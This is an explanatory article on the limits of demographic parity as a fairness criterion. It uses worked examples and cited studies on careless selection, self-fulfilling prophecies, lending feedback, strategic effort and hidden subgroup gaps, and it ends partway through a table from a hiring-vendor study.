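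The parity constraint may not have caused that increase. The original models used a standard threshold, while Narla set ThresholdOptimizer to maximise balanced accuracy, which can favour flagging more people when defaults are uncommon. This change also affects the measured loss of accuracy. In one of the bar exam evaluations, all three models reduced the gap by at least 96%, but the loss of accuracy ranged from 1 point for the random forest to 16 points for gradient boosting. The study has no unconstrained model that also maximises balanced accuracy, so its results don't show how much of that loss was due to parity.

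### When lower accuracy may not be a real loss

All of these calculations of lost accuracy assume that the labels are correct. Suppose that 60 applicants in each group are qualified, but biased managers recorded 30 of the 60 in group b as unqualified. A rule that selected exactly the 120 qualified applicants would make no mistakes, but measured against the managers' records it would appear to make 30, the same as the minimum calculated earlier.

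Equal selection rates alone would not identify the 30 people whom the managers had misjudged. Group thresholds can do so only if the scores still rank people correctly within the group. In the simulated admissions bias, the researchers changed the labels of randomly chosen admitted women. A model that learned from those labels would ideally give every woman three-quarters of her true probability of admission. The ranking of women would then stay the same, so a lower threshold for women could correct the bias. If the reviewers had instead undervalued women with career breaks, the ranking would be wrong, and a lower threshold would admit the wrong women.

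## Laziness: careless selection in one group

Demographic parity requires that a rule select the same percentage of each group, but it doesn't restrict which people the rule selects. A firm can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and random applicants from another. This is one of the two main objections to the criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro raised in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The other is the loss of accuracy when base rates differ.

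Hardt also gives the example of a luxury hotel chain that advertises a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to less affluent Black people, who are not. The campaign still satisfies demographic parity if the same share of each racial group sees the promotion.

The name "laziness" dates from at least 2017, when Hardt (2017) used it in *CS 294*, a lecture for a Berkeley course on fairness, to describe what a different criterion, equal accuracy in every group, would discourage. Makhlouf and colleagues later applied it to demographic parity itself. Despite the name, malice or a lack of data can produce the same result as laziness.

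### A worked example

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of two groups. Half of each group is qualified, and the employer selects 20 people from each. In group a it studies every application, and 19 of the 20 people it selects are qualified. In group b it draws names at random, so on average 10 of the 20 are qualified.

| | Group a (careful) | Group b (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 19 | 10 |
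| Unqualified people selected | 1 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 38% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 20% |
| Precision | 95% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 68% | 50% |

*Precision* is the share of selected people who are qualified. The demographic parity difference is 0 and the impact ratio is 1, the best possible values. Yet a qualified applicant is almost twice as likely to be selected in group a as in group b, and an unqualified applicant is ten times as likely to be selected in group b as in group a. Group b gets its full share of the places, but many go to unqualified members.

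Random selection can be recognised from its true and false positive rates, which both equal the selection rate, and its precision, which equals the base rate. This happens because it selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

Selection can also be worse than random. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a firm that hires six of ten men and six of ten women. Four of the women are qualified, but the firm hires only two of them. They present this as a problem of unequal base rates, since 30% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified. But six places were enough for all four qualified women. The firm hired 50% of the qualified women and 67% of the unqualified ones, whereas random selection would have hired 60% of each on average.

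### How random selection can improve the metric

Suppose the employer starts by selecting 20 people from group a and 8 from group b, all 8 of them qualified. The demographic parity difference is 0.12. The employer can close the gap by selecting any 12 of the remaining 92 members of group b, 42 of whom are qualified.

| Additional people selected from group b | Difference | Qualified people among the 20 | Precision |
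|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 next best (11 qualified) | 0 | 19 | 95% |
| 12 at random | 0 | 13.5 on average | 67% |
| 12 unqualified people | 0 | 8 | 40% |

All three choices improve the metric by the same amount, and the random one takes the least work.

Randomness also reduces the gap when an employer applies it to everyone. Suppose the employer replaces a share q of its decisions, chosen at random, with a lottery that gives every applicant the same chance. Then

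new gap = (1 − q) × old gap.

Suppose an employer selects 20% of one group and 8% of the other. If it then makes half of its decisions by a lottery with a 14% chance of success, the rates become 17% and 11%. The gap falls from 0.12 to 0.06, but the employer has become worse at choosing people in both groups.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment that limited how much the chance of selection could differ between similar people. The limit made decisions more random for everyone, not just for one group. Under the tightest limit, the gap in selection rates was 0.350, compared with 0.443 for an ordinary classifier, while the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 0.680 to 0.545. Under the two loosest limits, the F1 score also fell but the gap grew slightly, so randomness does not reliably produce parity.

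A decision-maker can use random selection to game an audit. Makhlouf and colleagues, following Barocas and Selbst, call it *masking* when a prejudiced employer chooses carefully from one group and randomly from the other to "make the numbers". Dwork and colleagues describe a variant in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

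If the employer interviewed the 20 people selected from each group in the worked example and then hired everyone who was qualified, it would hire 19 from group a and 10 from group b. The impact ratio would be 1 for interviews but 0.53 for jobs. Dwork and her co-authors say only that this practice "apparently occurs" and give no figures, so it is unclear how common it is.

### How it happens without malice

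The most common innocent explanation is a shortage of data about one group. *Classification* describes a company that has mostly hired from group a and therefore understands that group better than the other. A model trained on the company's records would have the same problem.

Suppose such a model has learned a lot about group a but only the base rate for group b. It gives 20 members of group a a score of 0.95 and the other 80 a score of about 0.39. Everyone in group b gets 0.5. These scores are calibrated in both groups, since about 50 people in each are qualified. With a threshold of 0.6, the employer would select 20 people from group a and none from group b. To achieve parity, it must also select 20 people from group b, but they all have the same score, so it has to choose at random. This gives exactly the results in the worked example.

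Real models rarely give everyone the same score. A model with too little data on group b is more likely to rank its members mostly by noise, so selecting the top 20% looks careful but is little better than choosing at random.

A shortage of data on one group matters only if the groups differ in relevant ways. If experience predicts good work equally well in both groups, the model can learn this from group a and apply it to group b.

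More data will not help if the features are uninformative. Slides from the Gender Summit list this as a separate cause of error, noting that features may be less informative or less reliably collected for minority groups. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which the same feature has opposite meanings. In one group, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance. In the other group, it is the reverse. An organisation that recruits from economics courses gets the strongest students from the second group and the weaker ones from the first. If equal shares of both groups study economics, its selection still satisfies parity. The error comes from ignoring group membership, which the organisation needs to know to interpret a student's choice of course.

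Some real systems work much worse for one group than for others. Makhlouf and colleagues cite a test of three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They also cite genetic risk scores for bone fractures that were derived largely from European populations and performed very poorly in a Chinese one. These examples do not involve parity constraints, but they show that the information behind a decision can be much less accurate for one group than for another.

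Experiments such as Rivas and Frank's have also found unequal error rates in parity-constrained models. A gap in base rates can produce these even if the model ranks people equally well in both groups, so they are not necessarily a sign of laziness.

### Whether parity causes the carelessness

Defenders of demographic parity reply that it permits careless selection but gives no reason for it. Xu and Strohmer argue that a model that maximises quality under a parity constraint must select well in every group. For example, if a test score is the only qualification, the best model admits the same top percentage of scorers from each racial group.

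Suppose a rule selects someone with a 40% chance of being qualified and rejects a member of the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping them leaves the selection rate unchanged and raises the expected number of qualified people selected by 0.3. When no such swap can improve a rule further, it selects the top scorers in each group. The group thresholds described earlier also select this way, and *FairRR* (2024) notes that the best rules have this form under many fairness criteria.

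This is a good reply to the claim that parity forces employers to choose badly, but it assumes that the decision-maker has informative scores, wants the most qualified people and can set a threshold for each group.

The first assumption fails in the example where everyone in group b scores 0.5. No swap improves the selection, so a lottery is the best rule under parity. But parity may not have made qualified members of group b worse off, because they have a 20% chance of selection under the lottery and would have had none with a single threshold of 0.6.

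An employer may also decide that careful selection in one group is not worth the cost. Suppose vetting costs $300 per applicant in group a but $1,000 in group b, because the employer knows less about the schools and firms that group b's applicants come from. Vetting 100 applicants then costs $30,000 in group a and $100,000 in group b. If an extra qualified hire is worth $5,000, the nine that careful selection finds are worth $45,000, so the employer saves money by vetting group a and choosing randomly from group b. Without a parity requirement, it might have hired only from group a. An employer that cares only about passing an audit has even less reason to pay for vetting.

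The third assumption often fails because the law limits the use of different thresholds for different groups. A model that has to use proxies to approach parity can select badly within a group, as in the hair-length simulation by Lipton and colleagues. In that case the constraint did cause the poor selection.

One response is to add a quality requirement. Bandi and Bertsimas (2021), in *The Price of Diversity*, acknowledge that parity does not require a model to choose the best people within a group. Their method changes some of the labels in the training data to bring the groups' selection rates closer together. It also limits how far the average grades and test scores of people with positive labels can move. But each average covers both groups together, so stronger choices in one group could offset weaker choices in the other. A separate limit for each group would guard against laziness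 more directly.

### Checks that can detect it

Any check for laziness needs information beyond group membership and the decision.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Labels for all qualified people, including those rejected | Unqualified people selected from one group |
| Equalized odds | Labels for everyone | Random selection at the same rate in every group |
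| Equal precision | Labels for the people selected | Qualified people rejected |
| Similarity condition | A measure of how similar any two people are, and each person's chance of selection | A lottery that gives everyone the same chance |

In the worked example, true and false positive rates each differ by 18 points and precision differs by 45 points, so any of the first three checks would reveal the problem.

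An auditor who checks only equal opportunity can miss careless selection. In an extreme example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a firm hires one of two qualified women and one of two qualified men, so the true positive rates are equal, but it also hires 94 unqualified men. Checking selection rates as well would reveal this, because the firm hires 98% of the men and 33% of the women.

A rule that satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity cannot show the basic form of laziness, in which it selects carefully from one group and randomly from the other. If selection from group b is random at a rate r, its true positive rate is also r. Demographic parity then requires group a to have a selection rate of r, and equal opportunity requires it to have a true positive rate of r. Group a's false positive rate must therefore also be r, which means that selection from group a is no better than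 random.

Equal accuracy is a weaker check because, as Hardt points out in a lecture, a firm can make up for rejecting qualified women by accepting unqualified men. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example with eight women and eight men in which five decisions are correct for each sex. All four women selected are qualified, but only two of the five men selected are.

Precision is often the most practical check, because an employer can observe how well its employees perform but not how well rejected applicants would have performed. But when base rates differ, equal precision doesn't show that an employer selected equally carefully from both groups. If 30% of group a and 90% of group b are qualified, careful selection from group a might have a precision of 90%, the same as random selection from group b. An auditor who can estimate base rates should therefore compare each group's precision with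 its base rate.

Unequal error rates do not prove carelessness either. In the earlier example with 60 qualified people in one group and 30 in the other, a perfectly informed employer that selected 45 from each had true positive rates of 75% and 100%. It rejected qualified people only because it ran out of places for their group. To distinguish this case from laziness, an auditor can subtract the false positive rate from the true positive rate within each group. The differences are 75 and 79 points for the perfectly informed employer, but 36 and 0 points for the employer that chose at random from group b.

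Every check that uses labels depends on the labels being right. Fairlearn recommends equalized odds to avoid random selection from one group, but warns that this criterion assumes the label is a good measure of what matters. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a health-care model that predicted patients' future spending. African-American patients had spent less on care in the past, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. An auditor who used spending as the label could miss this, while one who used illness would find it.

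Small numbers also make careless selection hard to detect. By the standard formula, detecting a gap between precisions of 80% and 65% with 80% power requires about 135 selected people in each group. True positive rates can be even less stable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) considers a group with only one positive label, where the true positive rate is 0% until the rule selects that person and 100% afterwards. A badly trained model might select everyone else in the group first. Selection rates do not have this problem, which is one reason they remain useful when labels are scarce.

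The similarity condition of Dwork and colleagues does not use labels. It requires that, for any two people x and y,

|P(x is selected) − P(y is selected)| ≤ d(x, y),

where d is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. Suppose two applicants from different groups have almost the same qualifications, and the distance between them is 0.05. If the applicant from group a has a 90% chance of selection and the one from group b has a 20% chance in a lottery, the gap is 0.70 and the rule violates the condition.

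The comparison has to include pairs from different groups, because a lottery within group b gives all its members the same chance and so never violates the condition there. But Dwork and her co-authors relax the condition between groups in the version of their method that enforces parity. To prevent careless selection, that version matches members of one group with the most similar members of the other, as far as parity allows, and bases their chances of selection on those matches.

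Dwork and her co-authors call finding a suitable distance one of the most challenging aspects of their approach. They suggest that a regulator could set the distance or a civil rights organisation could propose one, and they want it to be public and open to revision. A distance based on features that are uninformative about group b would have the same weakness as a model based on those features.

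### From detection to a remedy

Comparing error rates can reveal careless selection, but requiring them to be equal is not always a good remedy. In the example where everyone in group b has the same score, no rule based on that score can distinguish qualified from unqualified members of the group. Equalized odds would therefore require the employer to select randomly from group a as well. If the employer still selected 20 people from each group, the number of qualified people selected from group a would fall from 19 to 10, with no benefit to group b.

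Under equalized odds, the group whose members are hardest to predict limits the performance of the whole rule. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the decision-maker is harmed by poor information and so has a reason to improve it. This incentive works only if better information is available at a reasonable cost. *Classification* suggests a milder approach: measuring and reporting each group's error rates, which can encourage decision-makers to collect better data. If they cannot improve the predictions for one group, the textbook questions whether they should use machine learning for the decision at all.

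Better information can reduce the problem while preserving parity. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) proves that if selection rates stay fixed, replacing a predictor with a more informative one never lowers precision in either group. In the example, if the employer learned as much about group b as it knows about group a, it could still select 20 people from each group, and 19 of the 20 would be qualified in each.

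## Self-fulfilling prophecy: how poor selection harms a group later

If an employer selects carelessly from one group, the people it hires from that group will do worse on average, and their results may become a reason to hire fewer members of the group in future. Demographic parity does not prevent this, because it compares only current selection rates.

Dwork and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which a prejudiced decision-maker picks unqualified members of a group to "justify" discriminating against it later. They call this senseless, since the bad choices also hurt the decision-maker, but demographic parity does not rule it out.

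According to *Classification*, careless selection from one group is enough to give the whole group a bad track record, even if nobody plans it. Dwork and her co-authors also mention this version, with random selection as the cause. Carelessness is a more plausible explanation than deliberate sabotage, because it saves effort while sabotage only costs money.

A bad record can mislead employers about a group that has not changed. In other cases the group does change, either because selection harms the people selected or because a stereotype discourages people from acquiring skills.

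### Two rounds of hiring

The employer in the earlier example hired 20 of 100 applicants from each group, choosing carefully from group a and at random from group b. Half of the applicants in each group were qualified.

The next year, 100 new people apply from each group, and half are again qualified. The employer has 40 places and no longer has to satisfy parity. It gives everyone the same test, which 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified applicants pass.

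The employer combines the test result with last year's record, assuming that the success rate of its past hires is the base rate of the whole group. By Bayes' rule, passing the test multiplies the odds that a person is qualified by 4 (80/20), and failing divides them by 4.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, first year | 20% | 20% |
| Method of selection | Careful | Random |
| Qualified people among those hired | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
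| Base rate the employer assumes | 95% | 50% |
| Estimated chance that someone who passes is qualified | 99% | 80% |
| Estimated chance that someone who fails is qualified | 83% | 20% |
| Selection rate, second year | 40% | 0% |

In both groups, 80% of the people who pass and 20% of those who fail are actually qualified. But the employer rates people in group a who failed above people in group b who passed. It fills all 40 places from the 50 members of group a who passed.

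The 95% for group a measured how well the employer had chosen its hires, but the employer treated it as an estimate for all applicants from that group. Its 50% estimate for group b was right because its random hires were a fair sample of that group. If it had deliberately hired unqualified people from group b, that estimate would also have been wrong. A machine learning model can produce the same error if engineers train it on the results of past hires and its inputs reveal group membership.

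### Why the employer may never find the error

The employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed. In the second year, about 32 of its 40 hires are qualified. If it had hired 20 people from each group who passed, about 32 would still have been qualified. Excluding group b therefore doesn't reduce the number of qualified hires, so the employer has no reason to investigate.

More years of data would not solve the problem. Group b's record stays at 10 out of 20 because the employer hires nobody else from the group. Group a's success rate moves towards 80%, the rate among people who pass the test. Even if the employer assumed a base rate of 80% for group a, it would estimate that an applicant from that group who passed the test had a 94% chance of being qualified, compared with 80% for an applicant from group b who also passed.

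The simplest safeguard is to record how the employer selected each person and compare only people selected in the same way. An organisation could also accept some applicants at random to learn about people it would normally reject. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, warn that such experiments can be unethical, for example if a court decided bail by tossing a coin.

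Parity can also help if selection is careful. If the requirement had still applied in the second year, the employer would have hired 20 people who passed from each group, and about 16 of each 20 would have been qualified. The combined records would then be 35 out of 40 for group a and 26 out of 40 for group b. The gap in success rates would fall from 45 points to 22.5, but it would take eight such years to reach 5 points.

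### When selection harms the people selected

A loan can harm a borrower who is unlikely to repay it. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a bank that approves more applicants from a group with lower credit scores to close a gap in approval rates. If members of that group default more often, their scores fall. Rejected applicants may apply elsewhere, and the extra credit checks lower their scores too. The bank can therefore satisfy parity at first and violate it later.

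Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, work out when parity helps or harms a group in this way. In their model, a loan to someone with score x changes that person's score by an expected amount

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where ρ(x) is the probability of repayment, c₊ is the gain in score after repayment and c₋ is the (negative) change after a default. Rejection leaves the score unchanged. The change in a group's average score is

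average change = the sum, over all scores x, of (share of the group with score x) × (approval rate at x) × Δ(x).

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates lending in which repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and default removes 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the probability of repayment is above 67%. The bank needs a higher probability to make a profit. If a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at 80%. Loans to people between 67% and 80% help the borrowers on average but lose money for the bank. A parity requirement can benefit a group by making the bank offer these loans, but it can harm the group if it makes the bank lend to people well below 67%.

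Suppose 20% of group b have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20% have a 75% chance, 20% have a 60% chance and the remaining 40% have a 40% chance. In group a, 80% of people have a 90% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. Without a parity requirement, the bank lends to 80% of group a and 20% of group b, and group b's average score rises by 10.5 points.

Under parity, the bank must use the same approval rate for both groups. The most profitable rate depends on the size of group b:

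| Group b's share of the population | Approval rate for both groups | Change in group b's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 80% | −0.75 |
| 20% to 33% | 60% | +11.25 |
| 33% to 67% | 40% | +14.25 |
| Over 67% | 20% | +10.5 |

When group b is small, the bank makes some bad loans to group b rather than give up many profitable loans to group a. This over-lending lowers group b's average score. When group b is larger, bad loans to its members cost the bank more, so the bank chooses a lower common approval rate and group b benefits. When group b makes up more than two-thirds of the population, parity does not benefit group b, and the bank only cuts lending to group a from 80% to 20%.

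Liu and her co-authors prove that, in general, parity improves a group's average score compared with unconstrained lending if it raises the group's approval rate moderately. Beyond a certain rate, the group does worse than it would without parity, and beyond a still higher rate its average score falls. In the example, the gains and losses cancel at an approval rate of about 79%. If the chance of repayment the bank needs to expect a profit is always higher than the chance a borrower needs to expect a better score, unconstrained lending never lowers a group's average score.

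Equal opportunity can also help or harm the disadvantaged group. It avoids harm in some cases where parity does not, but it can make the bank lend less to that group than it would without any requirement. Parity never does this when the bank would otherwise approve a smaller share of that group than of the other.

The researchers then used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earned, parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while unconstrained lending and equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously, and none of the three policies lowered the average. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the researchers chose how much a borrower's score would change, with a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. The simulation shows that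 parity could do harm given realistic differences between groups, but not that it has.

In this model, if a bank underestimates a group's scores, it lends too little to that group, so parity improves the group's outcome in more cases than it would with accurate estimates. Careless selection in the past could cause this kind of underestimate by leaving a misleading record.

Liu and colleagues also propose a more direct alternative, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score without giving up more than a set amount of profit. In the example, the bank would ideally approve 40% of group b and leave group a's loans unchanged. This approach requires a good model of how loans affect people, while a parity rule does not.

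### When more lending helps both sides

Valdrighi and his co-authors extend this model by letting rejection lower a person's score and by having the lender apply the same rule again after the scores have changed. They ask whether a lender that gave more weight to fairness at the start could end up with a lower loss and a fairer result.

A lender can gain by lending slightly below its break-even point, as long as repayment raises scores. A borrower at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the borrower repays, their higher score makes the next loan profitable, and if they default, the lender can refuse the next loan.

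Parity does not always bring this benefit, because a lender can also close the gap by rejecting more people from the better-off group. Parity then helps only if the gain from lending to the disadvantaged group outweighs the loss of good customers in the other group, and if the disadvantaged group does not end up so far ahead that a new gap opens in the opposite direction.

In a simulation with the same credit data, the lender's later loss was lowest when it gave parity no weight. White applicants made up 88% of the population, and giving more weight to parity raised their threshold from about 600 to 700.

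Aiming to reduce the worst-off group's rejection rate without raising anyone's threshold worked better. The most profitable initial threshold for Black applicants was about 655. When repayment added 75 points, for every threshold from there down to about 580, a lower one would have been at least as good for both the lender and fairness, and better for at least one. When repayment added only 37.5 points, this range ended at about 620. The evidence therefore supports extending credit to more people in the disadvantaged group, which is only one way of achieving parity.

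The same study shows how a harmful policy can appear to improve a model when the lender monitors only accuracy. In one simulation, scores fell after a default and never rose. Lending to more Black applicants who were likely to default reduced the group's average chance of repayment. But it made the lender's later decisions more accurate, because the lender could correctly reject people whose scores had fallen.

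### Whether parity discourages people from acquiring skills

A stereotype can also come true because of how people respond to it. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models workers who decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see who has trained, so they rely on an imperfect test and on their beliefs about each group. If employers believe few members of a group are trained, they demand a higher test score from that group.

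Suppose a good job is worth $10,000 more than the alternative. In each of two groups, training costs $500 for 10% of people, $4,000 for 70% and $15,000 for the remaining 20%. The benefit of training depends on how much it raises a worker's chance of passing the test:

| Standard | Skilled workers who pass | Unskilled workers who pass | Value of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | 0.2% | $980 |
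| Moderate | 80% | 20% | $6,000 |
| Lenient | 98% | 65% | $3,300 |

Employers believe 80% of group a is skilled, so they use the moderate standard. Training is then worth $6,000, and 80% of the group trains. Employers believe only 10% of group b is skilled, so they use the strict standard, and only 10% of that group trains. Both beliefs are correct, even though the two groups face the same training costs.

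Now suppose the law requires parity, and group b is small enough that employers leave group a's standard alone. They select 68% of group a. Only 10% of group b is skilled, so employers must use the lenient standard to select 68% of that group too. Most unskilled workers now pass, so training is worth only $3,300, and most of group b still does not train. Employers still have a low opinion of the group, although its members now get good jobs at the same rate as group a's. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing" equilibrium.

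Parity can also break the stereotype. If the job is worth $20,000 instead, the values in the last column double. Without parity, training is worth $1,960 to members of group b, and most still do not train. With parity, it is worth $6,600, so 80% of the group trains. Employers can then use the moderate standard for both groups, and equal selection rates will continue even if the law no longer requires them.

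With the $10,000 job, a lower initial target would work better than immediate parity. If employers had to select only 26% of group b, they would use the moderate standard. Training would then be worth $6,000, so 80% of the group would train. The group's selection rate would rise to 68%, the same as in group a.

*Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It models selection as a contest for a fixed number of places. Each candidate chooses an effort level, m, which lowers their payoff by Cm²/2. C is higher for people who find it harder to prepare, such as students whose families cannot afford extra courses. A candidate's average quality equals their effort, and everyone selected receives a reward worth S.

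If S is large, candidates will try to reach a threshold only if the effort costs less than the reward. The highest threshold worth attempting is therefore about

√(2S/C).

Suppose S is 200. The highest threshold worth attempting is 20 for candidates with C = 1 and 10 for those with C = 4. Of 100 candidates, 40 have C = 1 and 60 have C = 4. Under parity, candidates compete only within their own group for its proportional share of the places.

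| Places | Average quality without parity | Average quality with parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 14 |
| 60 | 10 | 14 |

With 10 places, the low-cost candidates push the threshold up to 20, and the high-cost candidates give up. Parity reserves six places for the high-cost group, whose members start trying again, but average quality falls because they stop at 10. With 60 places, the low-cost group is too small to fill them all, so the threshold settles at 10 and the low-cost candidates have no reason to exceed it. Under parity they compete with one another for 24 places, which pushes their threshold to 20 and raises average quality.

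Emelianov and colleagues find that when rewards are large, parity usually increases the average effort of the under-represented group and reduces that of the other group. With small rewards, effort has little effect on who is under-represented.

The two models differ mainly in what causes the original gap and how much a person gains from effort under parity. In Coate and Loury's model, employers' beliefs can sustain a gap between identical groups, and parity fails if the standard becomes so low that training barely improves a worker's chances. In the contest, identical groups always have equal selection rates, so a self-confirming stereotype cannot cause the gap. The large reward also keeps some candidates in each group competing for that group's places. Parity is therefore more likely to discourage training where most applicants succeed and the reward is modest, and more likely to encourage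 effort where the reward is large and a group had given up hope of selection.

### How long a parity requirement must last

A temporary parity requirement may be enough if parity changes employers' beliefs or applicants' behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Hu and Chen in which employers must satisfy parity only in a temporary labour market, where workers start their careers. In the model, this leads to a fair long-term outcome in the permanent market, where the requirement doesn't apply.

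Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* models two identical groups over many generations. A college with limited places admits the most qualified people first, treats equally qualified people alike, and makes its students more likely to be qualified in the next generation. Chance alone still creates gaps between the groups, especially when the groups are small.

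If college is the only source of advantage, these gaps shrink and new ones appear. But if the group that is ahead also gets a slight extra benefit, such as better professional networks, a gap can become permanent. The researchers conclude that reaching demographic parity once does not guarantee long-term fairness. This is a reason to keep monitoring selection rates after a parity requirement ends, although their model does not test such a requirement.

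### What researchers have observed

Most of the evidence for these feedback loops comes from theory and simulation. Dwork and her co-authors cite only a private communication from Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, for the claim that some firms choose minority interviewees carelessly, so the claim is still a hypothesis about hiring.

*Classification* compares the careless version to the "glass cliff", the tendency of struggling firms to appoint women and people of colour as leaders. The comparison is imperfect because the bad results in a glass cliff come from the state of the firm rather than from poor selection, so even an excellent leader could acquire a bad record.

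The textbook cites two studies. Ryan and Haslam (2005) examined appointments to the boards of large British companies and found that, during a general fall in the stock market, companies that appointed women had tended to perform badly in the preceding months. Cook and Glass (2014) studied changes of chief executive at large American companies and found that weakly performing firms were more likely to promote women and people of colour, and that white men tended to replace these leaders if performance declined. The pattern of replacement comes closest to the last step of the prophecy, but most chief executives are white men, so a white male successor is weak evidence that the firm blamed the previous leader's group.

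A later meta-analysis by Morgenroth, Kirby and colleagues (2020), *The Who, When, and Why of the Glass Cliff Phenomenon*, suggests that the glass cliff exists but is modest. Among real appointments, the average effect was small and varied with the type of organisation.

The best field evidence on temporary preferences is more encouraging. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) studied American workplaces that became subject to affirmative action rules because their firms had federal contracts. Five years after the rules first applied, the Black share of employees was about 0.8 percentage points higher on average, and it kept growing at a similar pace after the rules stopped applying.

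Miller argues that the rules led employers to screen applicants better. The continued growth is hard to reconcile with a self-fulfilling prophecy in which preferential hiring gives a group a bad record and employers then turn against it. But the rules required employers to set goals and try to meet them, not to equalise selection rates. The study therefore supports temporary pressure to recruit more widely, but is weaker evidence about strict parity.

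## Equal overall rates that hide gaps in subgroups and single jobs

Demographic parity does not restrict whom a rule selects within a group, so it allows laziness and the self-fulfilling prophecy. For the same reason, two groups can have equal overall selection rates even when the rates differ widely between subgroups, or between the two groups' applicants for a particular job.

### Subset targeting

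Dwork and colleagues call one version of this problem *subset targeting*. An advertiser shows a product to members of one group who are likely to want it, and to members of another who are very unlikely to. Suppose each group has 1,000 members, 200 of whom would like the product, and the advertiser shows it to 200 people in each group.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Interested people who see the advertisement | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
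| Uninterested people who see it | 0 of 800 | 200 of 800 |
| Overall rate | 20% | 20% |

The demographic parity difference is 0, but the offer is useful only to group a. Nearly everyone who clicks on the advertisement will belong to group a, so a click reveals a person's group even though seeing the advertisement does not.

The smaller a subset is, the further its selection rate can be from the group's. If a rule selects 50% of a group, a subset that makes up 80% of the group must have a rate between 37.5% and 62.5%, but a subset that makes up half of the group or less can have any rate from 0% to 100%.

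Dwork and her co-authors also describe an advertiser who wants to reach people with AIDS under a parity requirement that protects people with HIV. Suppose a population of 100,000 includes 1,000 HIV-positive people, 200 of whom have AIDS. Showing the ad to 20% of HIV-positive people and 20% of everyone else satisfies parity for HIV status, but the 200 HIV-positive people who see it can be the 200 who have AIDS.

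A company could use the same method to exclude people with AIDS. If it refused to deal with all of them and with a random 20% of HIV-negative people, it could still reject HIV-positive and HIV-negative people at the same rate. Dwork and colleagues describe the lost business as small, but in this example the company would turn away 19,800 HIV-negative people to exclude 200 people with AIDS. The company loses little business only when the targeted subset is a small part of the protected group.

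### How pooling jobs can hide gaps

An audit can also hide gaps by pooling decisions about different jobs. Suppose 100 members of each group apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group a | Group b | Difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 60% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 45% | 45% | 0 | 1 |

The ratio of selection rates in each job is far below the four-fifths threshold, but the pooled rates are equal. If job 1 is the better job, group a gets only 30 of its 90 positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

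Equal overall rates can hide a disadvantage that a group faces in every job, if its members apply more often to the jobs that accept a larger share of applicants.

| | Group a selected | Group b selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 45 of 75 (60%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 30 of 75 (40%) | 0.5 |
| Both jobs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1 |

Group a is 20 points behind in both jobs, but three-quarters of its members applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling the jobs can also create a gap that no single job has. Comparing rates within each job avoids both problems. This is a form of conditional demographic parity, with the job as the stated characteristic.

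### Four million applications to one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pooling hides real gaps. It studies pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

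Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The study's selection rate is therefore the share of applicants pymetrics recommended rather than the share employers hired. But positions averaged 2,404 applications, so the researchers assume that employers rejected most applicants whom pymetrics didn't recommend.

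The pooled selection rates were 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. Every group passed the four-fifths rule, as in an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of positions.

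| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
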